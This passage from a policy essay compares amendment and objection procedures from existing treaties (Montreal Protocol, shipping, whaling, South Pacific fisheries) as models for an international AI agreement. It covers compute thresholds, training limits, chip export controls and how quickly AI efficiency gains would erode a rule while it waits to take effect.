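Under the shipping procedure, a third of the parties can block a change. Here that means ten objections, four more than the six opponents can raise. But if an agency copied the shipping rules' tonnage test and measured computing power instead, a single opponent with more than half of the members' AI computing power could block the change. It could also do so under a copy of the original Montreal consumption test.

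Under article 16 of the *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships* (1973), amendments on ship structure normally apply only to ships ordered after the amendment takes effect. An AI agency could likewise soften a new rule by exempting training runs already under way, but with 16 months' warning, companies could start many runs early to qualify for the exemption.

A leading state using the South Pacific procedure could argue that the lower threshold discriminates in fact, because only leading states have anything to report. That argument might fail on its own. But with three leading states voting against the threshold, 22 of the 24 yes votes would come from countries with no runs of this size, and the 2023 jack mackerel panel criticised a majority for giving too little weight to the states that did the fishing.

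The objector would also have to offer an equivalent measure. It might propose reporting the total computing power used at each of its data centres every month, so that the agency could notice a large run without learning what it was for. The panel would have to report by day 135. If it rejected the objection entirely, the state would have 45 days to comply, or it could start binding dispute proceedings, during which the lower threshold would not apply to it. A state could therefore file a hopeless case and use the delay to finish its next model.

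The chemical weapons procedure looks strongest, because 24 votes out of 30 are enough to bind everyone. It would also be the hardest test of whether three leading states would obey a rule they had opposed. They might obey a reporting duty adopted this way, but probably not a training limit.

### Binding votes and free objections

Binding adjustments suit rules that go out of date quickly, as compute thresholds do when training methods improve. States joining an AI agreement could keep this power as narrow as it is in the Montreal Protocol by letting the majority change an agreed threshold but not create a new kind of limit. They could also bar the majority from cutting the threshold more than tenfold every two years. Each government would then know before joining how fast the majority could lower the threshold without its consent.

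But no government has had to obey a Montreal Protocol adjustment it voted against. A leading state that thought a lower training limit endangered its security could leave the agreement or train in secret. Capping the size of each cut would only delay this problem, since two tenfold cuts would still lower the limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ operations.

Drafters could avoid some of these votes by writing the cuts into the treaty, as the 1987 Montreal text did with its 50 percent cut in CFCs. To keep pace with better training methods, an AI treaty could set a threshold of 10²⁶ and divide it by three each year, reaching about 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years. The leading states would have consented to every step when they ratified, and opponents would need votes to stop the schedule. But the negotiators would have to guess the rate of progress in advance.

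A free right to object lets a state reject one rule and stay in the treaty for everything else. In the example, an objector still reports its runs above 10²⁶, uses the shared definitions and admits inspectors. The other states also learn from its objection, on a known date, which rule it isn't following. This is much better than having a government accept the rule and then cheat, since the others might then rely on restraint that doesn't exist.

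Requiring states to object openly doesn't help enough with a training limit. Once one leading state announces that it will train above the limit, its rivals know they no longer gain anything by staying below it. A rule like the whaling convention's, which gives other states extra time to object after the first objection, could lead several of them to opt out too.

The *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* applies the same idea to withdrawal. Under article XI, a state that gives notice by 1 January leaves on 30 June, and any other member that gives notice within a month of hearing about it can leave on the same day. A similar clause would reassure a leading AI state that it would not have to stay bound after a rival left. But once one government gave notice, all five could be out within six months.

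### Equivalent measures and the leading states' consent

Requiring an objecting state to adopt an equivalent measure works best for testing methods. One state may have a better test than the agency's, and another may refuse to give foreign experts access to a model its armed forces use. The South Pacific panels also gave Russia and Ecuador a hearing that a simple vote would not have given them, and both stayed in the organisation.

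But those disputes were over a few thousand tonnes of fish. A training limit has hardly any equivalent alternative, because a measure that allowed larger runs would defeat the limit's purpose, and one that stopped the same runs would give the objector nothing. Review panels might also need to see the secrets the state was trying to protect. An agency could at least remove the incentive to stall by applying the original rule, or the panel's preferred alternative, until the dispute ended.

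The case for requiring the leading states' consent is more basic, since a training limit achieves little without them. If the United States were outvoted on a lower limit and left, the agency would also lose US reports and inspections in the US, so the other members could be worse off than before the vote. A government that has agreed to a limit is also more likely to pass the domestic law needed to enforce it.

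The drawback is that the states creating most of the risk can refuse to reduce it. If the agency required the consent of all five leading states, one no vote would keep all 100 runs in the example unreported. The remaining 25 states would face the danger but have little say, so they would have less reason to pay for the agency or follow its rules.

A treaty can rest on consent without giving each state a veto. Negotiators could reverse the 30-day rule in Scher and colleagues' draft, so that an emergency cut to a threshold stayed in force unless both the United States and China rejected it, though either might refuse to sign a treaty with that rule. An individual veto is probably unavoidable at first for training limits, but it is harder to justify for reporting, where one state's refusal does less harm.

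### Who could cut off whose chips?

The Montreal Protocol restricts trade with countries that have not joined it, and Scher and colleagues' draft would similarly deny non-members AI chips and the machines used to make them.

This would be a strong reason for most of the 25 other states to stay, because they couldn't replace the chips themselves. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and the treaty would need its cooperation, but China would object to its joining as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept the rules and inspections without signing, as it already does for nuclear safeguards.

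The threat is much weaker against a leading state. If the one outvoted state in the example designed most of the chips, the 24 supporters could hardly punish it by withholding them. It could instead withhold chips from the supporters, so trade measures would strengthen its position.

China is harder to judge. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, which uses Chinese chips, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If both sites used their chips equally well, a training run that took 30 days in Tennessee would take about 14 months in Horinger. China therefore has much to gain from foreign chips and might accept some rules in exchange. But this comparison covers only one site in each country, and a threat to cut off supplies would give China another reason to expand its own chip production.

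Chips also last for years, so a country that lost its chip supply could keep using the chips it had, whereas a country that lost its supply of CFCs would eventually run short. How much this helps depends on the country's goals. If the world's computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the share held by a country with no new chips would fall to 38 percent of its original level after one year and 15 percent after two, which would be a serious loss for a government trying to lead in AI.

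It is a minor problem for a government that only wants to cross a fixed limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. At that rate, 1,600 chips could reach the draft's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a week, and 16,000 could reach 10²⁵. The 1,600 chips would have cost about $50 million in 2025. The draft requires departing states to give up their chips because a state could otherwise buy them while it was a member and use them after it left.

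The majority has more influence over leading states as a buyer of their companies' models. The 24 supporters could bar any model from their markets if its developer hadn't reported its training. A company that earned 40 percent of its revenue abroad, half of it in those countries, would risk a fifth of its revenue by refusing to file a report, which would not be worth it. The same threat would probably not persuade the company to give up training a model that it expected to dominate the market.

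Such a ban would also hurt customers, who would lose access to some of the best models. They could still credibly threaten one to enforce a reporting rule, because filing a report takes little effort and they would rarely have to carry out the threat. Market access could therefore support rules on reporting and testing, but neither market access nor chip controls seem able to make the main chip-designing state follow a training limit it rejects.

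### How far AI moves while a rule waits

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research by Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A score of 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

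The table applies that rate to each timetable, alongside the threefold yearly fall in training computation that Scher and colleagues cite.

| Timetable | Fall in cost | Fall in computation needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Pacific, from the vote, no objection: 90 days | 1.9-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Whaling, from the vote, after an objection: 180 days | 3.5-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Montreal, from the proposal: 12 months | 13-fold | 3-fold |
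| Novichok listing, from the proposal: 600 days | 68-fold | 6-fold |
| Shipping, from the proposal: 22 months | 110-fold | 7.5-fold |

The Montreal and shipping figures are minimums, as they assume that members vote as soon as the rules allow.

The column on computation is the better guide for a threshold counted in FLOP. If the computation needed falls threefold each year, better methods cancel out a tenfold cut in the threshold in about 25 months. The shipping procedure would take 22 of those months to bring the cut into effect, leaving about three, while the Montreal procedure would leave about 13.

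Cost is an imperfect guide to computation. Roodman and Bye measure what it costs to run a model, while a training threshold counts the computation used to train it. A company can use more computation to train a small model that is cheaper to run, so running costs can fall as training computation rises.

Prices also depend on competition and profit. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can charge a premium until rivals catch up. Cheaper chips also lower costs without reducing the number of operations. The rate varies by test, from 7- to 10-fold a year for games and puzzles to 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. Earlier estimates in *The Price of Progress* (2025) vary even more, from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics contest to as much as 1,000-fold for the price of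 model output at some levels of performance.

Researchers also disagree about how fast the computation needed to match an existing model is falling. *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it may fall 60-fold a year, though a reply calls this an overestimate. At that rate, a tenfold cut to a threshold would last less than seven months, and a Montreal-style adjustment would be out of date before it took effect. An agency would have to measure the rate itself and revisit its thresholds when the evidence changed.

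Rising spending has the opposite effect. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, or about tenfold over the 22 months of the shipping procedure, so the biggest developers are likely to cross the old threshold anyway. Lowering the threshold mainly brings in companies that follow them with cheaper methods. A delay in lowering it therefore does most harm when the danger comes from many developers gaining an ability that only a few had before.

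Even emergency procedures can be slow. The South Pacific fisheries commission's emergency measures take 90 days to bind its members, which would be too long after a sudden discovery in AI training.

Drafters can also choose whether a new training method is allowed before a decision is made about it. If the agency lists forbidden methods, a new method is legal until the members act. Scher and colleagues instead propose a list of permitted methods for medium-sized training runs, so a new method is forbidden until the agency approves it. Slow decisions then hold up useful research instead of letting dangerous research continue. A list of permitted methods would be hard to defend for ordinary software, but it makes more sense for the few runs near a training limit.

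### Assigning the rules

These differences suggest several procedures within one treaty.

| Kind of rule | Suitable procedure | Position of one leading state that votes no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting formats | Tacit acceptance, with a free opt-out for states that publish their own format | Free |
| Testing methods | Objection with an equivalent measure and a fast review | Must achieve the same result by its own method |
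| Reporting thresholds | Binding adjustment, with a majority of the leading states in favour | Bound unless enough other leading states join it |
| Inspection duties | Consent of every leading state | Can block the change |
| Training limits and bans on development | Consent of every leading state, preferably to a schedule fixed in the treaty | Can block a new limit but not a cut it has already accepted |

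The binding adjustment for reporting thresholds is the most ambitious of these proposals, and the United States would probably refuse it today. A fallback could set minimum duties, as the 1971 drug treaty does. A leading state that declined a lower reporting threshold could still have to report the additional runs it covers within six months of finishing them. The agency would learn about these runs late, but rivals would not have to guess about them for years.

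Members would argue about which procedure a rule belonged under. A majority could get around the leading states' veto by adopting a "test" that no large model could pass, which would amount to a training ban. A leading state could also claim that a new reporting form threatened its security.

Under the South Pacific convention, if members disagree about whether a question is one of procedure or substance, they must treat it as substance, which requires three-quarters of the votes instead of a simple majority. An AI treaty could similarly apply the more protective procedure whenever two leading states asked for it. They would sometimes abuse this to delay a harmless form, but that would be a smaller problem than losing a leading state because the majority had passed off a training ban as a test.
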